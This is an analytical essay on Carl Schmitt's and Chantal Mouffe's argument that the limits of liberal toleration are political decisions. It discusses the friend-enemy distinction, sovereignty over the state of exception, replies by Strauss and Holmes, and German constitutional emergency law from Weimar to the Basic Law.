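# Schmitt and Mouffe on how liberal orders exclude their enemies

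## Liberal toleration and the charge that its limit is not neutral

Toleration is the practice of leaving alone beliefs and ways of life that one thinks wrong. Liberal states tolerate many religions and moralities under a common law, which they generally present as taking no side among them. But they do not give the same protection to movements that would use their freedom to end everyone else's. Liberals usually regard this limit as impartial because it applies to any such movement, whatever its creed. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) and the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe (born 1943) dispute that it is impartial. They see the limit as a political decision that reflects the power of some people over others and could have gone differently.

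### Toleration, neutrality and the intolerant

The philosopher Rainer Forst, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, divides the concept into three components. The first is an objection, since someone who approves of a neighbour's religion, or does not care about it, is not tolerating it. The second is reasons for accepting the practice anyway, such as civil peace or respect for conscience, which outweigh the objection without removing it. The third is reasons for rejection, and toleration ends where these prevail. A Catholic who thinks Protestant worship is an error, opposes any ban on it, and would still want the police to prevent a human sacrifice shows all three. Forst calls toleration "normatively dependent" because the concept does not by itself determine its limits. The reasons for setting them in one place rather than another have to come from some other value,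 such as peace, equality or the will of God.

Older forms of toleration openly rested on the values of those in power. Under the Edict of Nantes of 1598, a Catholic monarchy let French Protestants worship on terms it set, and the minority accepted its inferior position. The claim to neutrality belongs to what Forst calls the respect conception, in which citizens treat one another as political equals and want their basic rights to rest on norms that all of them can equally accept. A political order is neutral in this sense if it does not favour any one of its members' conceptions of the good life. Liberals disagree over how much neutrality demands. The French authorities held that religious headscarves had no place in public schools because religious differences belong in private life. Critics of that kind of equality answer that it suits the ways of life that already kept religion private.

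The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known formulation of the problem of whether to tolerate the intolerant in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945, chapter 7, note 4). He wrote that unlimited tolerance "must lead to the disappearance of tolerance", so a tolerant society should claim the right to suppress the intolerant, by force if necessary. He added that suppression would be most unwise as long as argument and public opinion can keep them in check. *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, by the political scientist Yascha Mounk, reprints the passage in full.

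One retort, which Forst associates with the literary theorist Stanley Fish, is that drawing the line is itself an act of intolerance, so toleration ends as soon as it begins. Forst answers that this conflates denying toleration as a norm with refusing to tolerate that denial. The distinction is sound, and it refutes the idea that a state which bans a persecuting sect is no better than the sect, but it does not show that any particular ban draws the line in the right place. Forst himself warns that groups have often been labelled "intolerant" out of one-sidedness. He holds that toleration is a virtue only if its limits can be drawn in a justifiable, non-arbitrary way, which Schmitt and Mouffe doubt is possible.

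### The two critics

Schmitt taught constitutional law in Bonn and then Berlin during the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that Hitler destroyed in 1933. He wrote his most influential books in those years, including *Political Theology* (1922) and *The Concept of the Political* (first published in 1927). He had not supported the Nazis before they took power, but he joined the party in 1933, and contemporaries came to see him as the regime's "Crown Jurist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* records that he defended Hitler's extra-judicial killing of political opponents and worked to purge German jurisprudence of Jewish influence. He lost his influence in 1936 because of academic rivals, who thought him a careerist and a turncoat. After the war, the Allies briefly detained him as a possible defendant at Nuremberg. He remained unrepentant and never held an academic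 post again.

Mouffe comes from the opposite end of politics to Schmitt. With the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau she wrote *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), which proposed a left-wing project of "radical and plural democracy", and she has taught for many years at the University of Westminster in London. She reads Schmitt as someone who wants liberal democracy to survive his attack. In the introduction to *The Return of the Political* (1993), which Verso reissued online as *For an Agonistic Pluralism* (2020), she describes her aim as thinking "with Schmitt, against Schmitt".

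Scholars disagree about whether Schmitt's Weimar writings can be separated from his conduct under the Nazis. George Schwab, who translated him into English, reads them as an effort to save the republic, and believes that scholars would have judged them differently if Schmitt had not sunk so low between 1933 and 1936. Others, including David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman, find a continuity between Schmitt's ideas of law and sovereignty and fascist ideology. The dispute matters for how one reads Schmitt, but whether the argument about toleration is sound depends on whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows, not on his character. His record is a reason to look harder at the premises he had a motive to believe, such as his assumption that the life of a political community has a unique and supreme value. The argument about toleration does not need that assumption, and Mouffe,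 who has no sympathy for his politics, accepts most of the argument.

### The argument in five steps

Neither author sets the argument out in exactly this form, but each holds some version of every step:

1. Every order excludes someone.
2. The criterion of exclusion rests on values that the excluded reject.
3. The criterion does not apply itself, so someone must judge who falls under it.
4. Exclusion is therefore a political decision by those with power.
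5. Calling it neutral hides the decision and makes hostility worse.

Schmitt and Mouffe disagree about where the decision lies. Schmitt places it in a sovereign, whom he defines as whoever decides on the state of exception, an emergency in which the authorities suspend ordinary law to restore the conditions under which it can apply. Mouffe places it in a hegemonic order, a contingent arrangement that power sustains and that has come to look natural. No identifiable person need have made the decision at any particular time, and it may now be part of institutions and habits whose origin people have forgotten. Rival movements can contest this order and replace it. Schmitt wanted a state that draws a clear line between friend and enemy, within its borders as well as outside them, while Mouffe wants institutions in which most opponents face each other as adversaries rather than enemies.

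Suppose several towns along a river form a federation whose only rule is that no member may attack another. Another town applies to join, but its faith obliges believers to convert their neighbours, by force if preaching fails, so the federation turns it away. Even a very minimal rule therefore excludes somebody. Popper and nearly every other liberal would accept step 1 in this form. Mouffe, in *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, defends the broader claim that every order comes about by excluding other possibilities. That is true but proves less than it seems to, because a parliament that settles on one tax rate excludes all the other rates without excluding any citizen. The charge against liberal toleration is that it excludes people and their ways of life, as the federation clearly does when it turns the town away.

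The rule that keeps the crusading town out assumes that peace between neighbours matters more than their salvation, which the town denies. Step 2 follows almost directly from Forst's own point that the limits of toleration have to come from some other value. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, uses this step against John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, two philosophers of liberal democracy. As she reads them, both try to mark off a domain in which citizens who disagree about the good could still reach a consensus that excludes nobody. For Rawls this is a shared conception of justice, and for Habermas it is a fair procedure of discussion. She replies that values also conflict over justice and procedure. She accepts that some limits are necessary, but objects that liberals present them as requirements of morality or rationality when they should admit that they are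 political.

A liberal can accept step 2 and still defend the limit. A value is not mistaken just because someone rejects it, and a rule may be well justified even if the person it excludes refuses to hear the justification. Rawls tries to specify when this is so with his account of who counts as reasonable. But a liberal who accepts step 2 can no longer claim that the federation is neutral between its member towns and the town outside. The federation can still claim to be neutral among its members, which is all that the definition of neutrality above requires.

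Suppose a member upstream builds a dam, the fields downstream dry out, and the downstream town sends men at night to break the dam. Both towns accept the rule against attack, and each accuses the other of breaking it. Rereading the rule will not settle the dispute, because somebody has to decide whether cutting off a river is an attack. Schmitt likewise argues that legal norms often leave open how they apply to a concrete case, and that their content does not determine who decides. Popper's criterion has run into the same problem. Mounk reports that German writers have cited it in favour of outlawing the Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, while the British academic Matt Goodwin has applied the same reasoning to Muslim immigrants from Pakistan. *Between Domination and Justice*, a 2017 essay on toleration, describes a similar split over banning right-wing political activity,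 which some people think toleration requires and others think intolerant.

The natural answer is to appoint a judge. Modern legal systems have what lawyers call norms of competence, which name the court or official entitled to settle a disputed case, and the federation could do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Schmitt makes this objection. A wrong ruling may still bind the losing side, but it does not follow that anyone stands above the law. Schmitt replies that legal norms work only in a normal situation. Nobody can list in advance the emergencies that might end it or the measures they would require, so someone must be able to set the law aside, and that person or body is the real authority. Yet many present-day democracies seem to have nobody who could suspend the law altogether, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no legal order. Step 3 therefore establishes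 that someone must judge, but not that the judge is a sovereign.

Step 4 requires a further premise, and the argument depends on it more than on anything else. Referees also have to judge, yet nobody infers from this that a penalty is merely the referee's will. Schmitt and Mouffe need to claim that reasons cannot settle the decisive point. Mouffe openly states that properly political conflicts require a choice between alternatives that reason alone cannot decide. If she is right, a tribunal that rules on the dam is choosing between one town's idea of property and another's idea of a common river, and the towns with the votes or soldiers to appoint the tribunal have in effect already chosen. But if there are better and worse reasons for calling the dam an attack, the ruling is still an exercise of power, though it need not be only that.

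The claim that the powerful do the excluding is much easier to grant. Mounk, a defender of liberalism, writes that the people who decide whom to censor are almost by definition powerful and not marginal. He takes this as a reason to keep the limit narrow, so that the state suppresses violence and leaves offensive opinions alone. Schmitt, by contrast, held that the need for internal peace compels a state in critical situations to decide who its domestic enemy is (*The Concept of the Political*, page 46, quoted by Schwab).

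Step 5 concerns how those who exclude others describe what they do. Suppose the federation's council expels the downstream town and announces that it took no side and merely applied the rule. Schmitt argues in a footnote (page 21, note 2) that calling one's adversary political and oneself neutral, just or scientific is itself an unusually intensive way of pursuing politics. He saw the worst case in wars fought in the name of humanity, because the side that claims the word can treat its enemy as an outlaw from the human race, and then little restrains the fighting (page 54). The downstream town suffers a milder form of this treatment. It had a grievance about water, but is now seen as an aggressor with whom nobody feels obliged to bargain. Mouffe slips into similar language when she writes that those who reject the democratic rules of the game "thereby exclude themselves from the political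 community", as if nobody had excluded them.

The evidence that such talk makes hostility worse is thin. Mouffe points to the rise of the extreme right in Europe after the fall of communism. She argues that where the established parties grew alike and treated deep conflict as a thing of the past, voters looked for something to identify with in nation, ethnicity or religion, and came to see their opponents as enemies to destroy. Her interpretation is plausible, but she does not compare countries with more and less consensual politics, or separate this cause from others, such as unemployment. The language of neutrality may also reduce hostility. If the upstream town sends its own raiders next year, the expelled town can demand that the council apply the rule it said it was applying. The expelled town would have no such claim on a council that had simply declared it an enemy.

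## Schmitt's distinction between friend and enemy

The charge that the limit of toleration is a political decision depends on what makes a decision political. Schmitt answered that question in *The Concept of the Political*, which he expanded in 1932; the English translation follows that version. Legal writers usually defined politics as whatever concerns the state, and the state as something political, which he calls an unsatisfactory circle (page 20). The circle did little harm while people could tell affairs of state from private business. By his own time, he thought, state and society had become so entangled that religion, education and the economy no longer lay outside politics (page 22). He therefore looked for a criterion of the political that did not refer to the state.

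### The criterion

Schmitt supposes that morality rests on the distinction between good and evil, aesthetics on beautiful and ugly, and economics on profitable and unprofitable. The corresponding distinction in politics is between friend and enemy (page 26). He offers it as a criterion for recognising political conflicts, not a full definition of politics, and leaves open what governments ought to do. The distinction is also a matter of degree. People unite and separate in many ways, and a grouping becomes political when its members are so strongly bound to each other and divided from outsiders that killing and dying for the group become real possibilities.

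For Schmitt, the political enemy is a public one. Latin has separate words for the public enemy (*hostis*) and the private one (*inimicus*), and Schmitt points out that the Latin Bible uses the private word in the command to love one's enemies. He adds that in a thousand years of war with Muslim powers, it never occurred to a Christian to surrender Europe out of love for them (page 29). A soldier need not hate the people he fights, and hating a neighbour does not make him a political enemy. Petersen, in *Political Unity and the “Existential Meaning” of Conflict*, notes that the word "public" could make the definition circular again, since defining the political as public and the public as political would explain nothing. His solution is to call an enemy public when one fighting collectivity faces another. By this definition, Thomas Hobbes's imagined war of every individual against every other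 would not count as political.

Schmitt means "killing" literally, and he excludes competition, intellectual controversy and the sense in which all life is a struggle (page 33). He does not say that war is frequent or good, and he allows that the sensible policy may be to avoid it. Even neutrality is a political position, since a country can be neutral only where others might fight (page 35). But he never says how likely the fighting has to be. If it is enough that two groups could conceivably fight, almost every division is political. If they must be seriously prepared to fight, most of what politicians do is not political. Schmitt comes close to accepting this when he describes party intrigue and manoeuvring as parasitic forms of politics that keep only a trace of the original antagonism (page 30). His criterion therefore describes ordinary politics poorly, though it may still describe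 well the extreme case that ordinary politics has to prevent.

Schmitt argues that the distinction between friend and enemy is independent of those between good and evil and between profit and loss. An enemy may be morally good, and trading with him may be profitable, while a wicked or financially ruinous person need not be an enemy (page 27). Petersen adds that good and evil, or profit and loss, are unequal pairs in which we normally prefer one side, whereas someone can be an enemy without being worse than a friend in any respect.

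These arguments show that the concepts differ, but not that people pick their enemies without moral reasons, and one of Schmitt's own examples suggests the opposite. He ranks a speech that Oliver Cromwell, the Puritan ruler of England, gave against Spain in 1656 above every other modern outburst of enmity (pages 67–68). Cromwell told his audience that the Spaniard was their natural enemy because he was hostile to whatever was of God. This enmity rested openly on a view of good and evil. Schmitt can reply that Cromwell's reasons for the enmity are not what makes it political. That is fair, but then a liberal's decision to exclude a persecuting sect because persecution is wrong can be political in Schmitt's sense and also have a sound moral reason.

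### How a difference becomes political

Because the criterion concerns intensity, politics has no subject matter of its own, and any kind of difference can become political if it divides people sharply enough (pages 37–38). Suppose two millers on the same river compete for grain, and one undercuts the other until he goes bankrupt. The bankrupt miller hates his rival, but the two are not enemies in Schmitt's sense, because no group stands ready to fight another. Now suppose the millhands of the whole region come to see the owners as a class that they may have to defeat by force. The economic opposition has become political, which is how Schmitt understands Marxism wherever Marxists take the class struggle seriously. The workers then have to think about coalitions and compromises as well as wages (page 37).

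Religious differences can become political in the same way. Two churches in one country may disagree about the sacraments, denounce each other from the pulpit and forbid intermarriage without becoming political bodies. A church may even urge a believer to die as a martyr, provided he dies for his own soul and not for the church as an earthly power (page 48). It becomes political when it wages war or can forbid its members to fight in one (page 37). If loyalty to a church then outweighs loyalty to the country, and each side arms itself against its neighbours, the most important division is now within the state, and the result is civil war (page 32). Schmitt argues that the religious motives then give way to the demands of the political situation (page 38). The Thirty Years' War fits his description, since Catholic France fought beside Protestant Sweden against the Catholic Habsburgs.

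The British theorist Harold Laski and other pluralists of Schmitt's time took the strength of churches and trade unions to show that the state was one association among many, with no automatic claim to come first. Laski often cited the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck's failure to subdue either the Catholic Church or the socialists. Schmitt concedes that this largely refutes legal theory's idea of an all-powerful state. But he argues that the state still made the decision that counted, because neither the Church nor the unions could have stopped Bismarck from going to war, and neither was prepared to start a civil war (pages 42–43). If they had been strong enough to block a war but too weak to make the decision themselves, he says, there would no longer have been a political unit at all (page 39). This goes too far, because a country whose unions could halt an unpopular war by a general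 strike would have a weaker government than Bismarck's but would still have laws, courts and a common defence.

Schmitt argues that if pacifists' hostility to war became strong enough to drive them into a "war against war", they would have divided the world into friends and enemies as any other fighting party does (page 36). A cause is therefore not above politics merely because its goal is peace. This argument does not apply to pacifists who refuse to fight under any circumstances. Schmitt says that an individual who claims to have no enemies at most wants to live as a private person outside the political community. If a whole section of the population makes this claim, they may in effect be helping the other side (page 51). He adds that a people that disarms altogether will find a protector, who will then decide who its enemies are (page 52).

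If any difference can become political, a liberal state cannot draw up a permanent list of harmless ones. It may leave worship to private conscience for a century and then face a movement ready to kill over it. Most liberals can accept this, because their tolerance of religion does not depend on religion always being harmless. Popper advises against suppressing the intolerant while argument and public opinion keep them in check, so he already assumes that the same doctrine can be harmless at one time and a threat at another.

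### Who judges the threat

According to Schmitt, no general rule or neutral third party can settle a conflict between enemies. Only those involved can judge whether the adversary intends to negate their way of life, so that they must fight to preserve it (page 27). He thinks killing can be justified only to repel an enemy who poses an existential threat to one's own way of life, and that no ideal, programme or legal norm gives anyone the right to dispose of other people's lives (pages 48–49). He also holds that a people that lets someone else identify its enemies is no longer politically free.

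The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this reasoning as based on a collective version of self-defence. A woman attacked by a stranger in an alley cannot ask a judge whether she is in danger and how hard she may hit back. She has to decide for herself, and a group that believes its existence is at stake seems to be in the same position.

The analogy does not fully support Schmitt's argument, because courts review self-defence afterwards. They ask whether there was a threat and whether the force was necessary, and they sometimes convict the person who claimed to be defending herself. Others can therefore judge her decision later, even if she had to act before they could. Schmitt would object that between states the reviewing court would be another power that had taken over the right to name the enemy (page 49). This may be a good reason to distrust such a court, but it is not a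 reason to think that the states themselves always judge correctly.

Schmitt does not think that the people involved in a conflict always judge it correctly. He describes French aristocrats who praised the goodness and innocence of the common people shortly before the Terror of 1793, and upper-class Russians who romanticised the peasant before the Revolution (page 68). In his opinion, both groups had failed to recognise their enemies. He writes elsewhere of distinguishing "correctly" between the real friend and the real enemy (page 37). But if the people involved can be wrong, and Schmitt can see this from outside, then taking part in a conflict is not the only way to understand it. Schmitt had the benefit of hindsight, but a neighbouring government or a defector may also know more about a rival's plans than a frightened population does. A weaker argument remains, that the people who would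 suffer from a mistake have a strong claim to make the decision. However, both sides in a conflict can make this argument, and it gives neither a reason to accept the other's judgement.

A further difficulty is that a group has no biological life to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a political community can die while all its members live on. Distinguishing friend from enemy therefore always helps to settle what the community is and who belongs to it, rather than merely responding to a threat against a community that already exists.

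In an imaginary town, the older families hold a yearly festival and the newer ones stay away, though both pay taxes and take turns on the night watch. The council then declares that the festival makes the town what it is, and that those who reject it threaten the town's existence. This declaration turns the newer families from townspeople who disliked a festival into enemies, and it helps create the identity they are supposed to threaten. If the council drives them out, it is hardly doing what the woman in the alley did. The Encyclopedia makes the same point about Schmitt's theory as a whole, which calls for suppressing or expelling internal enemies who do not share the community's idea of itself.

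In Schmitt's defence, a conquered people may lose its language, its courts and its self-government even if nobody dies, and few would say its members had nothing to defend. The objection does not rule out collective self-defence of this kind. But the members of any large group disagree about which of their institutions are worth killing for, so "the people" cannot recognise a threat to its way of life until somebody has settled what that way of life is. Schmitt ultimately leaves that decision to the sovereign.

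### Competitors and debating partners

Schmitt argues that liberals try to do away with the enemy by redescribing him as a competitor in economic life and a partner in debate in intellectual life (page 28). In his account, endless competition and discussion replace the clear distinction between war and peace. A politically united people becomes an audience with cultural interests on one side, and a workforce and a mass of consumers on the other (pages 71–72). Schmitt grants that there are liberal policies on trade, schools and churches, but he says there is no liberal politics, only a liberal criticism of politics (page 70).

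Schmitt traces all this to individualism. A political community must be able to ask its members to die for it. But if political thinking begins and ends with the individual, as Schmitt says liberals believe, then nobody else may dispose of an individual's life, and the demand has no justification (page 71). Hobbes ran into the same problem. In a review reprinted in the English edition of Schmitt's book, the philosopher Leo Strauss notes that for Hobbes, a man who flees battle in fear of his life acts dishonourably but not unjustly, because the state exists to protect life. Yet a liberal can say that people who enjoy the protection of a common defence owe one another a fair share of its risks. Schmitt does not discuss this answer and assumes that an individualist who accepted any such obligation would be inconsistent.

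When Schmitt complains that liberals treat enemies as competitors and debating partners, he also overlooks the possibility that the enmity has ended. French Catholics and Protestants killed each other for decades in the sixteenth century but no longer do. Someone who sees a Protestant neighbour as a fellow citizen with different beliefs is not missing an enemy. Schmitt's complaint is strong only where the other side still means to fight and a government keeps proposing talks because it cannot imagine anyone refusing a reasonable compromise.

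Opponents can also be something between enemies and debating partners, a wide range that Mouffe later tried to cover with her idea of the adversary. Petersen thinks Schmitt's remarks on secondary forms of politics inside the state already point in that direction. His example is Helmut Kohl, the conservative chancellor when Germany reunified. Kohl was strongly hostile to socialists and Social Democrats throughout his career, but he never thought it illegitimate to be one.

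### A world without politics

Schmitt makes two easily confused claims about the future of enmity: the descriptive claim that nobody can abolish it, and the value judgement that a world without it would be trivial.

Schmitt supports the descriptive claim with cases like those above. Pacifists who want to end war by force have to fight one, and a people that lays down its arms comes under someone else's protection. Economic conflicts do not stay economic, because those who lose by free exchange may resist by other means. Schmitt concludes that state and politics "cannot be exterminated" (page 78). But all these arguments depend on some group still being willing to fight, and he admits that this might change. He writes that a completely pacified globe is conceivable. It might contain interesting contrasts, competitions and intrigues, but nothing for which anyone could require people to sacrifice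 their lives or shed blood (page 35). If humanity became so united that even civil war was impossible, there would still be culture, economics, morality, law, art and entertainment, but no politics and no state. He does not know whether or when this will happen (pages 53–54).

Schmitt therefore shows only that, as long as others are prepared to fight, no group can escape enmity by declaring that it has no enemies. This is enough for the argument about toleration, which concerns societies that do face such people. To condemn the hope of a peaceful world, he also needs the value judgement.

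Schmitt officially takes no position on whether a world without politics is desirable, saying that the question does not matter for his definition (page 35). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless attributes to him the view that life in such a world would be shallow, because nothing would call on people to serve anything higher than their own satisfaction. The Encyclopedia objects that even if this were so, it would not follow that readiness to kill or die for a political community gives life meaning, let alone that nothing else can. Schmitt's own martyr is a counterexample, since he gives up his life for something higher than his own contentment without needing a political enemy.

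### Strauss's objection

Strauss (1899–1973) published his *Notes on Carl Schmitt, The Concept of the Political* in 1932. He agreed with Schmitt that liberals had only hidden politics behind unpolitical language, not abolished it. But he wanted a more radical critique of liberalism, and argued that Schmitt still reasoned within the liberal way of thinking he attacked.

Strauss starts from Schmitt's concession that the globe could be pacified and politics could disappear. If politics were inescapable, nobody would need to affirm it. Since Schmitt clearly minds the prospect of its disappearance, Strauss infers that he must be affirming politics as good as well as recognising it as a fact (paragraphs 22–23). The reason for this affirmation cannot come from politics itself, because a nation at war does not wish for dangerous enemies and values being dangerous only as a means of saving itself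 (paragraph 24). Strauss concludes that Schmitt's reason must be moral.

Strauss finds the reason in Schmitt's choice of words. Schmitt's list of what would remain in a world without politics ends with "entertainment", followed in the original by an "etc." that seems meant to cover it up. Schmitt calls the rivalries of that world "perhaps very interesting", and Strauss hears disgust in the phrase (paragraph 27). Schmitt fears a life in which nothing is serious. Strauss continues that people can guarantee agreement only if they stop asking what is right, and that those who keep asking may end in a quarrel to the death (paragraph 28). Yet Schmitt never says openly that he is defending the seriousness of that question. Strauss attributes this to Schmitt's view that ideals are private choices that bind nobody else, which is itself a typical assumption of a liberal society (paragraph 31). This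 view prevents Schmitt from calling politics a duty, so he has to describe it as inescapable.

Strauss makes his central objection in paragraph 32. Someone who affirms politics as such, leaving morality aside, affirms fighting as such, whatever the fight is about, and is neutral between all the groups that might face one another as enemies. Unlike the private citizen who wants to keep out of trouble, he is eager for a decision, but he does not care which one. The liberal respects all "honest" convictions, so long as their holders treat the legal order and peace as sacrosanct, while the man who affirms politics as such respects all "serious" convictions, those that people are ready to fight for. He is just as tolerant as the liberal, but with the opposite intention, and Strauss calls his position "a liberalism with the opposite polarity".

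Strauss thought Schmitt praised politics only as a first step, meant to clear the liberals out of the way so that the conflict could be between two opposed answers to the question of what is right (paragraph 33). But Schmitt does not give his own answer in the book.

Strauss's objection that Schmitt is neutral holds against the theory as Schmitt states it, even though Schmitt condemns some wars. He calls it "sinister and crazy" to demand that people kill and die so that trade may flourish for the survivors (page 48), and he accepts killing only in the face of an existential threat. But he lets the participants alone decide whether they face one, so the restriction doesn't stop anyone who claims that they do. A trading nation, for example, can get around it by declaring that commerce is its way of life.

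Schmitt can tell the federation of river towns that it took a side when it turned away the town with a duty to convert its neighbours. The only reason he can give the federation for keeping that town out, instead of joining its crusade, is that the federation's members happen to live in one way and not another. The liberal's reason is that peace allows people of different faiths to live together. Strauss's comparison also confirms that the federation is not neutral towards the town outside.

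### Holmes's reply

The American political theorist Stephen Holmes defended liberalism against Schmitt in his 1993 book *The Anatomy of Antiliberalism*. According to Costello's (1994) review of the same title, Holmes argues that liberal societies can make binding decisions, raise armies and govern distant empires. He also argues that liberals did not believe that laws apply themselves. In the constitutional state that John Locke envisaged, the rule of law held the executive personally accountable for the hard choices it had to make. Another review of the book, First Things' *anti antiliberalism*, reports a related complaint. Liberals originally appealed to rights against arbitrary rule, but their critics contrast rights with duties instead, which makes people who were resisting tyrants appear to have been shirking obligations.

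The argument so far is that liberals have always known they had enemies, and Schmitt half agrees. He writes that the alliance of economic freedom, technology and parliamentary government long ago finished off its "old enemy", the remains of the absolute state and the feudal aristocracy (page 76), which would hardly have been possible if liberals could not tell friend from enemy. He can still answer that liberals practise politics while describing it as something else. Holmes's empires illustrate this, since their rulers often said they were bringing commerce and civilisation. Costello adds that Holmes makes his task easier by defining liberalism mainly through its theorists from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century. This lets Holmes answer a criticism of modern liberal practice by defending what earlier liberals wrote, although Schmitt was writing about the practice of the 1920s.

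Schmitt also feared that liberal states would be too divided to survive, and the record on this is mixed. The National Interest's *Carl Schmitt’s War on Liberalism* (2015) compares West Germany with East Germany and South Korea with North Korea, and concludes that Schmitt misjudged which kind of state was strong and which was weak. West Germany outlasted its rival, but it had American protection, as South Korea did, and South Korea was a dictatorship for much of the Cold War. The Weimar Republic, which Schmitt knew best, collapsed. These cases show that liberal principles do not doom a state, but not that a liberal state is safe whatever it does about its enemies.

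One of the five steps in the argument against neutrality, the claim that every order excludes someone, holds in a modest form. Schmitt does not prove that a community needs an enemy to exist, but a tolerant society that faces people who would destroy it has to oppose them, as Holmes would agree. Two other claims also hold: the criterion of exclusion rests on values the excluded reject, and someone must judge who falls under it. Schmitt's further claim that only the participants can judge does not hold.

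The claim that exclusion is a decision by those with power still needs the premise that reasons cannot settle whom to exclude, and Schmitt's friend-enemy criterion does not support that premise. He speaks of recognising enemies correctly, which implies that there are facts to get right, and Strauss argues that the most serious quarrels are about what is just. The accusation that liberals hide their decision behind a claim of neutrality applies to those who deny having any enemies. A government that names the movement it bans and gives its reasons in public hides much less. The friend-enemy criterion also cannot settle whether talk of neutrality makes hostility worse. For that, Schmitt relies on a separate argument about wars in the name of humanity.

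## Who decides that someone is an enemy of the constitution

A constitution can forbid attempts to overthrow it, but somebody has to decide who is making one, usually while the accused deny it. Schmitt thought that whoever makes the final decision in a serious enough crisis stands above the law. German history allows a fairly direct test of that claim. The Weimar president could suspend basic rights by decree, whereas under the Basic Law, adopted in West Germany in 1949 and now in force throughout the country, a court decides whether to ban a political party.

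### Rules, normality and emergencies

Schmitt (1922) opens *Political Theology* by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. In a foreword to the English edition, the political theorist Tracy Strong explains that this means deciding both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. Schmitt argues in the rest of the first chapter that every legal order needs such a person.

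The argument starts from the gap between a general rule and a particular case, which divided the river towns over the dam. Schmitt's example is public order. In a divided country every party claims to want the general good, but a military bureaucracy, a self-governing town of merchants and a radical party would each have a different idea of what disturbs public order (pages 9–10). He concludes that every legal order consists of decisions as well as norms, and few lawyers would disagree.

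Schmitt adds that norms require a normal situation, since there is no norm "that is applicable to chaos" (page 13). A law that gives heirs a month to register a will works only if the registry is open and the streets are safe. Somebody has to secure these conditions, and for Schmitt the sovereign is the one who definitively decides whether they exist. He is right that norms depend on normal conditions, but the people who maintain those conditions need not have any authority over the law. In a low-lying town, for example, dyke wardens make it possible to register wills by preventing floods, but they have no authority over the law of wills.

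Schmitt's remaining premise is that no norm can fix in advance what an emergency is or what it will require. Suppose the charter of the river federation lets the council seize boats during a flood. One winter traders bring the plague, and the council wants to seize houses, but the charter mentions neither. Schmitt infers from such possible cases that emergency powers "must necessarily be unlimited", and that a constitution can at most indicate who may act (page 7).

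This does not follow. People can rule out certain responses to all emergencies without foreseeing each one. The charter can forbid the council to kill the sick or to stay in office for more than a year, whatever the danger turns out to be. Schmitt could answer that one day a town might survive only by breaking such a limit. He may be right, and the council might then break it, but that would not show that it had a right to. Schmitt bases such a right on the state's right of self-preservation, so that in an emergency "the state remains, whereas law recedes" (page 12). This is a judgement about what matters most, which facts about how rules work cannot establish.

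### Who may act, and within what limits

Norms of competence can name who decides, but they can also require the consent of parliament, put a time limit on a measure or let a court review it afterwards. Schmitt knew this from Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which let the president take the measures necessary to restore public security and order but allowed parliament to demand that he end them. Schmitt saw parliament's control as a typical liberal attempt to avoid the question of sovereignty by dividing powers. He thought it affected only the conditions for using the president's power, which was itself unlimited (page 11).

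Most constitutional lawyers of the time disagreed. Another sentence of Article 48 let the president suspend seven listed basic rights, from which they inferred that he had to respect the rest of the constitution. According to George Schwab's introduction to *Political Theology*, Schmitt cited the drafting history to argue that the list limited only which rights the president could suspend, not what other measures he could take. Both sides agreed that the article gave the president discretion but disagreed about how much.

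Schmitt grants that time limits, mutual controls and lists of powers make the question of sovereignty less important, but denies that they remove it (page 12). He praises the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin for treating sovereignty as indivisible. Bodin argued that if a prince had to consult the people before setting aside a law, prince and people would take turns at ruling, which he thought absurd (pages 8–9). The Basic Law now divides the decision in this way. Under Article 115a, the Bundestag, the elected parliament, decides by a two-thirds majority whether the country is under armed attack, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, must consent. A joint committee takes over if the Bundestag cannot meet, and even then nobody may obstruct the work of the Federal Constitutional Court. Germany has never had to use these rules, so nobody knows how well they would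 work in a war, but they are coherent without a single sovereign.

Schmitt can say that the sovereign is whoever could in fact suspend the law, whatever the constitution provides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a person would need the support of a large and powerful part of society. If soldiers and officials ignored a chancellor's emergency decree, he would not have suspended the law. The power to declare an emergency therefore depends partly on whether other people agree that there is one, which a court ruling may influence.

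In *Dictatorship* (1921), Schmitt distinguished a commissarial dictator, who uses extra-legal force to defend an existing constitution, from a sovereign dictator, who creates a new one in the people's name. He counted the Weimar president's powers as commissarial, so the president could suspend the constitution but not abolish it. In practice this limit depended on the president. On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, President Paul von Hindenburg signed a decree suspending all seven of the rights that Article 48 allowed him to suspend, and it remained in force until the end of Nazi rule. An emergency power can evidently destroy the constitution it is supposed to protect, which is a good reason to divide the power and limit it strictly, but Schmitt had spent the previous decade arguing for broader emergency powers.

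### The equal chance

By 1932 the Weimar Republic's enemies could also hope to destroy it by voting. The Nazis and Communists could bring down a government with a vote of no confidence, a simple majority could pass ordinary laws, and leading commentators held that a two-thirds majority could change even the foundations of the constitution. In *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), Schmitt asked why a minority should obey laws that its opponents make. He answered that in a parliamentary state the minority has an equal chance of becoming the majority later. Without that chance, the law would be only the will of whoever won.

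But a constitution that is open to every aim has to offer the same chance to a party that means to be the last to enjoy it. Such a party can win a majority legally and then, just as legally, close the door behind it. Schmitt argued that the chances are unequal even before that, because those in office have a threefold advantage:

1. They interpret vague terms such as "public security", "danger" and "necessary measures".
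2. In doubtful cases, everyone else has to presume that they are acting legally.
3. They can enforce their orders at once, even if a court later finds the orders illegal.

Suppose an interior minister bans an opposition rally shortly before an election, calling it a danger to public order. The police disperse the crowd, and the following spring a court rules that the minister was wrong, but by then the election is over. Schmitt thought that governments use such advantages of office with restraint only while the parties trust one another. Once each party suspects that its rival would never give up power again, neither can risk letting the other govern.

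Schmitt concluded that a constitution must protect a core of principles from every majority, or else stay neutral even toward a majority that wants to abolish it. Schwab's summary lists liberalism, private property and religious toleration as possible core principles. Only parties committed to preserving the existing constitution would then get an equal chance. Schmitt accepted that a neutral reading of the constitution could work in a country like England, where the parties accepted the rules anyway.

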